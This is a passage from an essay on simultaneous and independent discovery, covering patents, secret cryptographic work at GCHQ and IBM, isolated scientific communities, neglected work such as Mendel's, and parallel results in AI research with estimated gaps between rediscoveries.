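
In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley uses the history of major inventions to attack the usual justification for patents. Patent law refuses to protect obvious inventions because society would have got them anyway. Lemley argues that if several people invent nearly everything important at about the same time, the same reasoning makes patents on those inventions hard to justify. He thinks the exceptions often come from accidents or mistakes in an experiment.

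Lemley gives several reasons why inventors converge. They respond to the same customer demand. A part such as a battery may suddenly become cheap enough to make many new products possible. Most inventions are also small steps, and each step is likely to come soon after the one before it. These are good reasons to expect short delays for inventions that follow a visible change in costs or demand, but they don't apply to laboratory accidents.

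One of his main cases is the steamboat, for which he cites a history that names eight inventors, including Robert Fulton, James Rumsey and John Fitch. In the 1780s, before the federal government took over patents, American states issued steamboat patents to different people. Fulton, whose boat entered service in 1807, got his patent decades after other claimants. The case is strong evidence that the steamboat didn't depend on Fulton, but most people wouldn't call inventions some twenty years apart simultaneous.

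A patent can also change what other inventors work on, so we can't work out what would have happened without the first inventor by removing him and leaving the others' dates as they were. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Lemley quotes a historian who thinks that others were experimenting independently along similar lines. Watt's broad patent then pushed later inventors toward other designs, and Lemley says one of these finally made steam engines practical. Without Watt, somebody might have built his engine a few years later, but his rivals, with no patent to avoid, might also have taken longer to find the better design.

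Lemley also cites evidence that between 90% and 98% of modern patent suits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But this is a share of lawsuits, and few patents are litigated. At Cohen and Ishii's average of 19 suits per thousand patents, at most about 2% of patents would have led to a suit against an independent inventor. Lawsuits don't show how many independent inventors, if any, the other patents had.

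The objections to lists of multiples also apply to Lemley's cases, and he himself refers readers to Brannigan and Wanner for a more skeptical reading of the history. Schmookler's complaint about grouping different inventions under one name applies to both the steam engine and the steamboat. Potter's 38% is well short of "almost all".

Lemley proposes defending patents on the grounds that they start races and that inventors work faster for fear of losing. If he is right, the patent system is partly responsible for simultaneous invention, and removing one competitor would slow the others down, as Cohen and Ishii's estimate for established companies suggests.

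### Why the estimates are so far apart

The share of inventions with a duplicate ranges from a few hundredths of a percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on the source.

| Source | What counts as a duplicate | Share | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, from interference decisions | An interference that reached a decision | 0.02% of applications | While the rival applications were live |
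| Cohen and Ishii | Involvement in an interference | 0.6% of applications; 5% in biotechnology | While the rival applications were live |
| Clancy, from novelty rejections | A later application that failed | About 8% of patents | Ten years |
| Cotropia and Schwartz | Any later rejection for lack of novelty | 14% of patents | Ten years |
| Potter | A parallel success or near-success | 38% of major inventions | No fixed limit |
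| Lemley | Similar work at roughly the same time | "Almost all" significant technologies | No fixed limit |

The difference comes partly from how similar two inventions have to be. In the interferences that Ganguli and colleagues studied, more than three quarters of an application's claims were in dispute on average, whereas a novelty rejection may concern a single claim. Lawyers can also separate inventions that a historian would group together. In February 2017, judges ruled that the Broad Institute and the University of California had claimed separate inventions in their dispute over CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, although someone compiling a list of multiples would very likely have put the two teams in one entry.

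Cost also affects which independent inventions appear in interference records. Interferences were much cheaper than infringement suits, but they took an average of 623 days to resolve. The companies involved had a median of 110 patents, compared with one for patent holders in general. A small company that discovered a rival might have sold its rights, made a private deal before an examiner noticed the overlap, or given up, as Gray did with the telephone. Some inventions that two people made independently weren't worth patenting for either of them.

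The largest difference is between famous inventions and average ones. Important problems attract more rivals, so major inventions can often be duplicated even if patents in general rarely are. Suppose one patent in a thousand covers a major invention, and 0.3% of the others are duplicated. The overall share would be 0.3% if major inventions were duplicated at the same rate, 0.34% if 38% of them were, as in Potter's count, and only 0.4% if Lemley were right and all of them were.

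## Discoveries repeated behind secrecy, war or neglect

Truncation removes long gaps from the record only if the second team can learn of the first team's result. Sometimes it can't, because the first discoverer worked for an intelligence agency, lived on the other side of a war, or published in a journal few people read. The second team then keeps working until it finishes, even if that is long after the first team.

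### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first needed a shared secret key, which somebody had to deliver. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key that decrypts it. American academics announced the idea in 1976, and it now protects much of the traffic on the internet. In December 1997, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, revealed that three of its employees had discovered it before the Americans did.

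James Ellis had the idea of encrypting messages without a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that the armed forces were struggling in the 1960s to manage vast quantities of secret keys. Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secure communication needed some shared secret. Then he came across an October 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting telephone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line, and could subtract it afterwards because he knew what he had added. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The system was impractical, but it didn't require the two callers to share a secret beforehand.

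Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether the same thing could work for ordinary encrypted messages, and he proved within a few minutes that it could. His proof uses three enormous tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a secret number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*, to the sender. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* together in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*. The recipient looks up *z* and *k* in the third table, which gives *p*. If the tables are big and jumbled enough, nobody can work back from *x* to *k*. Ellis wrote this up for his colleagues in January 1970.

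No one could build such tables. The smallest would have had 2^100 entries, or about a million trillion trillion, according to Cocks's 2008 talk *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*. GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no reason in principle why the scheme should fail, but he couldn't think of a way to implement it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem several times between 1970 and 1973 and found nothing useful.

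Clifford Cocks solved the problem in a note dated 20 November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends out their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. For example, if the primes are 3 and 5, *N* is 15. To send the message 7, the sender divides 7^15 by 15 and sends the remainder, 13.

The recipient can undo this by working with each prime separately. Since 3 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 − 1, she cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves a remainder of 2. Since 5 × 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 − 1, she raises 13 to the power 1 and divides by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7, the original message. An eavesdropper could do the same after factoring 15 into 3 and 5, but factoring a number hundreds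 of digits long is far harder.

Two months later, Malcolm Williamson described another method, in which the message crosses the line three times. In the autumn of 1974 he thought of a simpler one that lets two people create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Suppose they agree openly on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2^4 divided by 11, which is 5. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret and divides by 11. Both 5^3 and 8^4 leave a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. Williamson didn't write up this method until 10 August 1976.

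### The same steps in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in a paper for a New York conference in June 1976, though Cocks dates the paper to January. They had neither a working method nor a proof that one could exist, and Ellis remarked, "They are where I started in 1969". In November 1976 they published a way to create a shared key. It was the same as Williamson's later method, except that they required the number in the position of 11 to be prime. On 4 April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology issued a method based on factoring, named RSA after their initials. Cocks's version is a special case of RSA, and Ellis calls the differences superficial.

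The gap was therefore about six years and five months for the idea, three years and four months for the factoring method, and two years for the shared key. If we date Williamson's discovery by his written report instead of his recollection, the last gap falls to three months. That report came two months after the New York conference, so the written record alone can't show that he was first.

Most of the delay in these three gaps was the wait for a second person to doubt that a shared secret was necessary, so the gaps are not separate measurements of how long a replacement takes. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method. After the conference, the academics took five months to reach the shared key and ten months to reach RSA. Once Diffie and Hellman had stated the problem in public, anyone could work on it, whereas at GCHQ only a few people knew it existed.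 If Ellis had been able to publish in 1970, some academic might well have found the factoring method before Cocks did.

Nobody seems to have leaked the idea. Diffie and Hellman did not know of GCHQ's work at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie was ready to accept the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ later released two of Ellis's papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. Later accounts can still confuse the history. NSA's 2021 tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the factoring method, although Ellis himself credited Cocks.

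The academics also found things that GCHQ had missed. Cocks says Ellis learned from the first Diffie–Hellman paper how to solve the problem of authentication, or proving who sent a message. GCHQ had not used its own methods partly because it worried about authentication. In October 1977, Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented another scheme, based on the puzzle of finding which numbers in a set add up to a given total. The scheme turned out to be insecure, but Ellis says nobody at GCHQ had anticipated it.

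GCHQ had already found three of the five main results that academics reached by the end of 1977. The sample is tiny, but we can compile it from public results without knowing what else is in GCHQ's files. It suggests that the share of results duplicated over several years, on a problem that mattered a great deal to both groups, was much higher than the 2.5–5% for protein structures.

Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepts GCHQ's claim to the mathematics but thinks the agency never understood its significance. Cocks gives more practical reasons, including that 1970s technology wasn't up to the job. He dates the earliest experimental hardware to about 1980 and commercial products to about 1985, so the academics' methods also had to wait for better machines. If GCHQ had published everything immediately, the world might have had the theory six years sooner, but the products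 might have come only a little sooner or at the same time.

### Differential cryptanalysis

A team at IBM kept a different kind of cryptographic discovery, differential cryptanalysis, secret for much longer. Coppersmith explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team developed DES, an encryption method, around 1974, and that the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking such methods. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted versions. Some differences between them appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key.

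Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1990. Shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press, Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, told them that IBM had known about the attack in 1974. They write that his team took it into account when designing the S-boxes, the tables DES uses to scramble data. According to Coppersmith, this meant that an attacker would need the encrypted versions of more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. An encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL cites the journalist Steven Levy as saying that the US National Security Agency asked IBM to keep the technique secret.

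IBM's secret may have helped lengthen the sixteen-year gap. DES was public, and cryptographers spent years looking for weaknesses in it, but IBM had strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, so anyone who tried something similar on DES would have found little. Biham and Shamir say that a different cipher, FEAL, prompted the first version of their attack.

Biham and Shamir also thank Henry Gilbert and Matthew Kwan, who had carried out related attacks on some of the same ciphers. Without Biham and Shamir, someone else might therefore have made the discovery within a year or two, even though IBM's earlier discovery had gone unpublished for sixteen years. The chance of rediscovery probably rose as researchers gained more ciphers to attack, but the constant-rate formula doesn't account for such a rise.

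### Mathematics on both sides of the Iron Curtain

Soviet and Western mathematicians often worked without reading one another's work. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, in Leningrad, published a booklet describing a method for making the best use of limited resources. He had developed it after a plywood manufacturer asked how to divide work among its machines. In 1947 George Dantzig, who was working on planning for the US Air Force, independently formulated the same type of problem, now called linear programming. The gap is eight years if the discovery is the problem and a way to approach it. But Dantzig also produced the simplex method, a step-by-step procedure that suited the new electronic computers and was not in Kantorovich's booklet.

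The gap was shorter for NP-completeness, one of the central ideas in computer science. Some problems, such as fitting classes into a school timetable, have solutions that are quick to check but seem slow to find. Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed in 1971 that a fast method for any one of certain problems of this kind would give a fast method for every problem of this kind. Leonid Levin published essentially the same result in Moscow in 1973, but he had already presented it in talks, so the actual gap was less than two years.

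The best study of isolation gives a reason to doubt the conclusion these examples might suggest, that two isolated communities will make roughly the same discoveries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened when the First World War split scientists into two camps, one around Britain, France and later the United States, and the other around Germany and Austria-Hungary. Foreign journals arrived very late, organizers canceled international conferences, and after the war the Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

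Iaria and his coauthors looked at papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to work from the scientists' own country. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately, so it is more likely that scientists didn't know about the new work than that they read it and refused to cite it.

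The two camps also began to study less similar topics. Iaria and his coauthors compared the titles of papers using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. The similarity between the camps fell by half a standard deviation relative to the similarity among papers from the same country. Scientists who can't read a rival's results have no reason to avoid repeating them, but they are also less likely to be working on the same question. We can therefore record gaps between isolated communities only for problems they still had in common. Kantorovich and Dantzig both had planning problems to solve, and Cook and Levin had both inherited the theory of computation from the 1930s.

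The productivity results from Iaria and his coauthors give some indirect evidence, although the study didn't count duplicate discoveries. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the enemy's best work also coined fewer new scientific terms and did less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

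The decline suggests that many of the missing German results took American biochemists years to replace. If they could have reproduced those results within a few months, losing access should have done little harm. Wartime disruption doesn't easily explain the decline, since the comparison holds within the same country and when Iaria and his coauthors leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work. But the lack of foreign papers could also have slowed researchers in other ways, such as by leaving them to repeat experiments that had already failed abroad.

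The collapse of the Soviet Union was the reverse case, because it suddenly brought Soviet and American mathematicians together. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied American mathematicians after 1992, when many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. They found that the two countries had specialized in different areas of mathematics, and that Americans in the areas where Soviet mathematicians were strong published less after the newcomers arrived. This fall in output isn't a measure of how much of the Americans' unfinished work would have duplicated Soviet results, because it may have a simpler cause. Iaria and his coauthors cite the study as an example of newcomers displacing other people when the number of jobs and journal pages is fixed.

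### Work that few people read

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, in the journal of a natural history society in Brno. They showed that parents pass on traits in separate units, so a trait can disappear in one generation and return in the next. Hardly anyone saw the significance until 34 years later, in 1900, when three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar findings within a few months of one another.

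Three rediscoveries of Mendel's laws within a few months do not fit a rate of one every 34 years. At that rate, the chance of two more within a year of the first is about one in 2,300. Either biologists had become ready for the idea, for instance because they by then knew much more about cells and chromosomes, or the three rediscoverers influenced one another. Historians have long questioned how much each of them had understood before reading Mendel. If biologists had become ready, one working in 1895 might have expected the laws of inheritance within five years, while one in 1866 would have had to wait decades.

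The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss left an even longer gap. Around 1805, while working out the orbits of asteroids, he found a shortcut for the calculation that breaks a signal into its component frequencies. He never published it, but his editors included it in his collected works in 1866, after his death. James Cooley and John Tukey published the method in 1965. It is now called the fast Fourier transform, and engineers use it in devices from medical scanners to mobile phones. Historians later noticed that Gauss had used the same method.

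Gauss had little reason to publicize the shortcut. The direct calculation on *n* measurements takes about *n*² steps, and the shortcut takes about *n* log₂ *n*. With a dozen measurements, roughly what Gauss had for one asteroid, that saves about two thirds of the steps. With a million, the shortcut takes about 50,000 times fewer steps, but nobody could have handled a million measurements before electronic computers. The gap is 160 years only if we exclude people who found much of the shortcut in between, such as the physicists Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos in 1942.

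The table gives the gaps for the eight cases.

| Discovery | First discoverer | Later discoverer | Gap | What kept them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Secrecy |
| Encryption by factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | Secrecy |
| Creating a shared key in public | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years | Secrecy |
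| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years | Secrecy |
| Linear programming | Kantorovich, 1939 | Dantzig, 1947 | 8 years | Separate communities |
| NP-completeness | Cook, 1971 | Levin, 1973 | 2 years or less | Separate communities |
| Laws of inheritance | Mendel, 1866 | De Vries, Correns and Tschermak, 1900 | 34 years | Neglect |
| Fast Fourier transform | Gauss, about 1805 | Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | 160 years | Neglect |

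The median gap in these eight cases is about seven years, compared with about one year for the cases from historical lists. But three of the eight come from the same episode at GCHQ, and people remember the Mendel and Gauss cases because the gaps were so long.

### Discoveries that nobody else seemed close to making

*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, was an attempt to collect discoveries that nobody else was anywhere near making. The person who started it argued that researchers who want to make a difference should learn from such cases, and suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. Others proposed many more, and historians have looked closely at two of them.

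Shannon's theory, published in 1948, concerns how much information a noisy line can carry. The opening post put the closest earlier work twenty years before and said that nobody had got much closer since. Shannon's best-known formula for the limit is

*C* = ½ log₂(1 + *P*/*N*),

where *C* is the number of bits per sample, *P* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. If the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise, each sample can carry two bits.

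Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, went back to the papers of the time and found that at least six people besides Shannon put forward similar theories in 1948. The French engineer Jacques Laplume published in April, a few months before Shannon. William Tuller said he had finished his basic work by spring 1946, when he learned that Shannon was working on the subject, and that he didn't see the details of Shannon's work until 1948. Shannon acknowledged that others had developed similar formulas independently.

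Most of these people had found a cruder formula by counting how many voltage levels a receiver could tell apart through the noise and taking the logarithm. In the example above, Tuller's version would give about 2.3 bits per sample instead of two. Only the mathematician Norbert Wiener came close to Shannon's derivation, using probability and much the same measure of information. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi credited both men with independently finding the formula for that measure, called entropy, in 1948, according to *New identities for the Shannon-Wiener entropy function with applications* (Bruen, 2021). The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had used essentially the same formula half a century earlier for a different problem.

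But Shannon also proved that, with suitable codes, people can communicate at any rate below the limit with as few errors as they like. Rioul and Magossi name nobody else who had this theorem in 1948, and Wiener had not based his work on a precise communication problem. They quote a historian of the formula who calls it an idea whose time had come, and a textbook author who says the times were not ripe for information theory. Both can be right, because without Shannon engineers would still have had a rule relating noise to capacity in 1948, but they might have waited years to learn that nearly error-free codes existed. Someone in the LessWrong discussion guessed that opening up a field so thoroughly usually takes five to ten people between five and twenty years.

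In the other case, the geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered transposition in maize, the movement of some pieces of genetic material from one place on a chromosome to another. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that other scientists had mostly dismissed and derided her findings, and that transposition became widely accepted only after molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. The National Academy of Sciences' *Barbara McClintock* (2024) likewise compares her with Mendel and says people took decades to appreciate how general and significant transposition was.

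In *The Real Point is Control*, Comfort (1999) checked this story against interviews and newly available archives and rejected much of it. Maize and bacterial geneticists accepted transposition immediately, and others confirmed it repeatedly in the early 1950s. But these geneticists didn't accept McClintock's theory that movable elements control how an organism develops. Comfort adds that the doubters included people who had discovered transposition independently.

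The dates in the National Library of Medicine's *Controlling Elements* fit this account. McClintock discovered transposition in early 1948, and two researchers at the University of Wisconsin had confirmed it by the summer of 1951. A confirmation isn't an independent discovery, so we can't count this as a three-year gap. But other geneticists got the same results so soon, some of them independently, that without her the discovery would probably have been delayed by much less than 35 years. People had arrived at that figure by counting from her discovery to her Nobel Prize in 1983.

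Participants in the discussion also cast doubt on other candidates. One quoted Einstein as saying that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905". Another pointed out that a Princeton group was already looking for the faint radiation left over from the early universe when Bell Labs researchers found it by accident. When someone nominated a 2021 model of how alien civilizations might spread, another participant produced a rough draft on the same subject from 2016. No list of multiple discoveries would have included the draft, which he never finished because he didn't think the result mattered enough.

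The shape of the Earth is a stronger example of a discovery that was not repeated. A participant quoted an article's claim that people discovered the Earth is a sphere only once, in Athens in the fourth century BC, and that everyone else learned it from there. Chinese astronomers had more than two thousand years to discover it independently and apparently didn't, which is rare for a separate and capable community. Others objected that Chinese sailors might have known without leaving a record, or that scholars might have resisted the idea for reasons of their own.

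### Which long gaps are still missing

Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal a secret only when there is clearly nothing more to gain by keeping it, which is much easier to show once outsiders have found the same thing. He also says that he will mention only techniques that are already public knowledge, so his history would leave out any GCHQ discovery that nobody outside had repeated.

Opening every file after a fixed period would still not produce a fair sample of gaps. Suppose an agency keeps every discovery secret for 25 years before publishing it, and historians record only those that outsiders had repeated by then. Under the constant-rate formula, the recorded gaps would average 6.3 years if the mean replacement delay were seven years, 10.8 if it were thirty, and 12 if it were a hundred. With secrets kept for decades, we can therefore tell a short delay from a long one, which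 we can't do with only the year or so before an ordinary publication. But we can hardly tell a long delay from a very long one unless we also know how many secrets nobody repeated.

The known examples of neglected work are biased in a different way. We know about Mendel because biologists eventually wanted what he had found. Neglected discoveries that nobody came to need are also missing. The ones we know about may have waited a long time because nobody had a use for them yet. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that Mendel was decades ahead of everyone else but made little difference, because biologists recognized his work at about the time they would have made the discovery anyway. His field advance may therefore have been close to zero, despite a gap of 34 years.

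## Parallel results in AI research

Mendel's article reached few of the biologists who could have used it. But AI researchers usually learn of one another's results within weeks, since most of them post papers on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. Because this disclosure window is so short, we should expect few twins even if somebody else would soon have repeated every result. If the mean replacement delay were one year and every result became public a month after its discovery, only 8% of discoveries would have a twin, and the twins would come about two weeks apart.

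### A search through conference papers

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) searched systematically for twins among 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2025. ICLR is one of the largest AI conferences, and it makes both accepted and rejected papers public. Like Kim and colleagues in their study of physics papers, Huang looked for papers from the same year with nearly parallel future vectors, which reflect the later work that builds on each paper.

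| Test | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, nearly parallel future vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three other ICLR papers cite each one | 334 |
| Both belong to an identifiable topic | 162 |
| Both belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that preprints are part of the reason. A team that sees a rival's preprint before the conference deadline can cite it, so its paper becomes a follow-up instead of the parallel discovery it would have been in a slower field. Huang also notes that AI papers often look alike because researchers aim at the same benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

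The preprint explanation is plausible, but the comparison with physics isn't valid because the studies counted duplicates differently. Kim and colleagues took each paper's closest neighbor and read 80 of the most-cited papers by hand. Huang reports that 975 pairs, or 0.20% of the initial pool, pass an automatic test, which requires that neither paper cites the other and that at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cite its partner. That percentage depends on how many bad pairs were in the pool. If all 975 pairs were real twins and involved different papers, the duplicated share among the 22,302 papers with future vectors would be 4.6%, about twice the estimate for physics. If only the four same-topic pairs were real, it would be 0.02%.

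The automatic test also rejects twins whose authors acknowledge each other. ICLR accepted two papers in 2017 that had introduced the same probability distribution, and three in 2023 that had introduced much the same way of generating images. Their authors cited one another, so the test would reject them. Judging by their titles, the two papers in the one pair that Huang presents as confirmed did not make the same discovery. One is about finding the lengths that matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe robot hands.

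Searching by wording instead of citations has a different problem, because near-identical papers may come from one team splitting or recycling its work. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes a search for authors who had sent the same work to a conference twice. Among 22,423 papers submitted to AAAI-26, another large AI conference, pairs with an author in common tended to have more similar titles and abstracts.

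The systematic search gives no usable figure for the share of results that were duplicated, and it records only the year of each paper. To measure gaps in days, we have to rely on cases that researchers remember.

### Six dated cases

The six cases below are a hand-picked list, and nobody knows how many AI discoveries without a twin they should be set against.

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses something like a photograph into a few random numbers and learns to rebuild it from them. Training a network means adjusting its settings to reduce its errors, and a random draw in the middle gets in the way. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam and Danilo Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind in London found the same way around this. They wrote the draw as

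*z* = *μ* + *σε*,

where *ε* is random noise from outside the network, so training can still adjust the average *μ* and the spread *σ*.

The Concrete distribution, also called Gumbel-softmax, does something similar for a random choice between categories. The network produces a blend, such as 90% cat and 10% dog, instead of choosing "cat" outright, and it can move the blend closer to a single category as training goes on. The first name comes from Chris Maddison and colleagues, and the second from Eric Jang and colleagues.

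Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an image by moving it along a path. In the simplest version, the path from noise *x*₀ to image *x*₁ is a straight line,

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tx*₁,

and the network learns the velocity, *x*₁ − *x*₀. A pixel that starts at −1 and should end at 3 has a velocity of 4 and passes through 0 a quarter of the way along. Xingchao Liu and colleagues called their version rectified flow, Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden called theirs stochastic interpolants, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues used the name flow matching.

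Speculative decoding speeds up large language models, which normally write one word (or piece of a word) at a time. A small model drafts several words, and the large model checks them all at once. If the small model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.4, the system keeps the word 80% of the time. With a corresponding rule for replacing rejected words, the text has exactly the same statistics as if the large model had written all of it. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind both found this.

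Sparse autoencoders help researchers interpret language models by breaking up a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and so did Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

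In the last case, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published similar recipes for training a model to reason through long problems.

| Idea | First paper | Next paper | Gap | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, 20 December 2013 | Rezende and colleagues, 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Kingma and Welling later described the other team's work as independent |
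| Concrete or Gumbel-softmax distribution | Maddison and colleagues, 2 November 2016 | Jang and colleagues, 3 November 2016 | 1 day | Jang's team credited Maddison's with an independent discovery |
| Flow matching | Liu and colleagues, 7 September 2022 | Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 30 September 2022 (Lipman and colleagues followed on 6 October) | 23 days | Lipman's team described the other two papers as concurrent |
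| Speculative decoding | Leviathan and colleagues, 30 November 2022 | Chen and colleagues, 2 February 2023 | 64 days | Chen's team stated that it had worked independently and that the core idea was the same |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Cunningham and colleagues, 15 September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 4 October 2023 | 19 days | Bricken's team described the other group's investigations as independent |
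| Reasoning recipes | DeepSeek (R1), 22 January 2025 | Moonshot AI (Kimi k1.5), 22 January 2025 | 0 days | Both came out on the same day, but after a demonstration by OpenAI |

The evidence of independence comes mostly from the authors' own statements. These are quite credible when a team volunteers that someone else had the same idea first, as Chen's did. But Google and DeepMind had the same parent company by then, so ideas could have passed between them informally. The sparse autoencoder teams also shared a starting point, a September 2022 Anthropic paper about how networks pack many features into few neurons. One of Cunningham's coauthors, Lee Sharkey, had helped publish an interim report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022. Measured from that report, the gap is nearly ten months instead of 19 days, and Bricken's team had plenty of time to read it.

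Conference deadlines also bring publication dates closer together. The papers on the Concrete and Gumbel-softmax distributions appeared just before the ICLR deadline of 4 November 2016. If one team had got its method working in August and the other in October, both might still have posted their papers that week.

The six gaps average 22 days. In a slow field with a disclosure window of about six weeks, we would expect recorded pairs to be about 22 days apart on average, whatever the replacement delay. The formula gives an average gap of 21.6 days for a mean delay of six months and 22.5 days for a mean delay of sixty years, a difference too small to detect with six pairs.

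### Catching up with o1

OpenAI released a preview of a model called o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also showed that o1 did better with more training and with more time to work on a question. But OpenAI kept the details of its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

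DeepSeek and Moonshot both released their reports on 20 January 2025, and preprints followed two days later. The recipes were strikingly alike. Each company gave a model problems with answers that a computer could check, had it make several attempts at each one, and rewarded the attempts that ended in the right answer. DeepSeek scored every attempt against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

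If one attempt in four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempt a score of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right attempt. Moonshot also compared each attempt with the group average. Neither company used some techniques that many researchers had expected to need, such as a second model to grade each step of the reasoning.

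If DeepSeek had never existed, other researchers could still have read a similar recipe on the same day, in Moonshot's report on k1.5. Given that o1 existed, the replacement delay for the published recipe was short. Some effects of R1 might have come later, though, because DeepSeek released a model that people could download and Moonshot released only a report.

The four months between o1 and the two recipes are not a gap between independent discoveries, because both companies knew from OpenAI that the approach worked, roughly what it involved, and that it was worth spending money on. This knowledge helped them a lot even without the recipe, much as Diffie and Hellman helped other academics by publicly stating the problem of public-key cryptography.

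It is much harder to say how long the world would have waited without o1. DeepSeek already had one of the main ingredients, because it had used group scores to train a model on mathematics in a paper from February 2024, seven months before o1. It might have gone on to long chains of reasoning by itself, or it might have spent 2024 on something else. These two companies would probably have taken at least four months unaided, though another laboratory may have been closer without announcing it.

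The catch-up time depends on what counts as catching up. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1, but did not publish the training method until January 2025.

### Matching GPT-3

Ben Cottier studied an earlier case of catching up in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he researched mostly in 2022. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and published an equally good model, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

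Cottier found that different organizations lacked different things. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but in his view they didn't realize how useful such models would be, or how predictably making them bigger would improve them, until GPT-3 showed it. Other organizations understood this as soon as they read the paper, but lacked the money or the expertise. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million in computing, including failed attempts, and that OPT-175B cost $6 million, partly because Meta had better chips. Much of the 23-month delay was spent waiting for the price to fall and for skilled people to become available.

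Publishing details saved rivals only a modest amount of time. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, copied GPT-3's published training settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks shortened its project by a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks, so the same missing information can delay some groups much longer than others.

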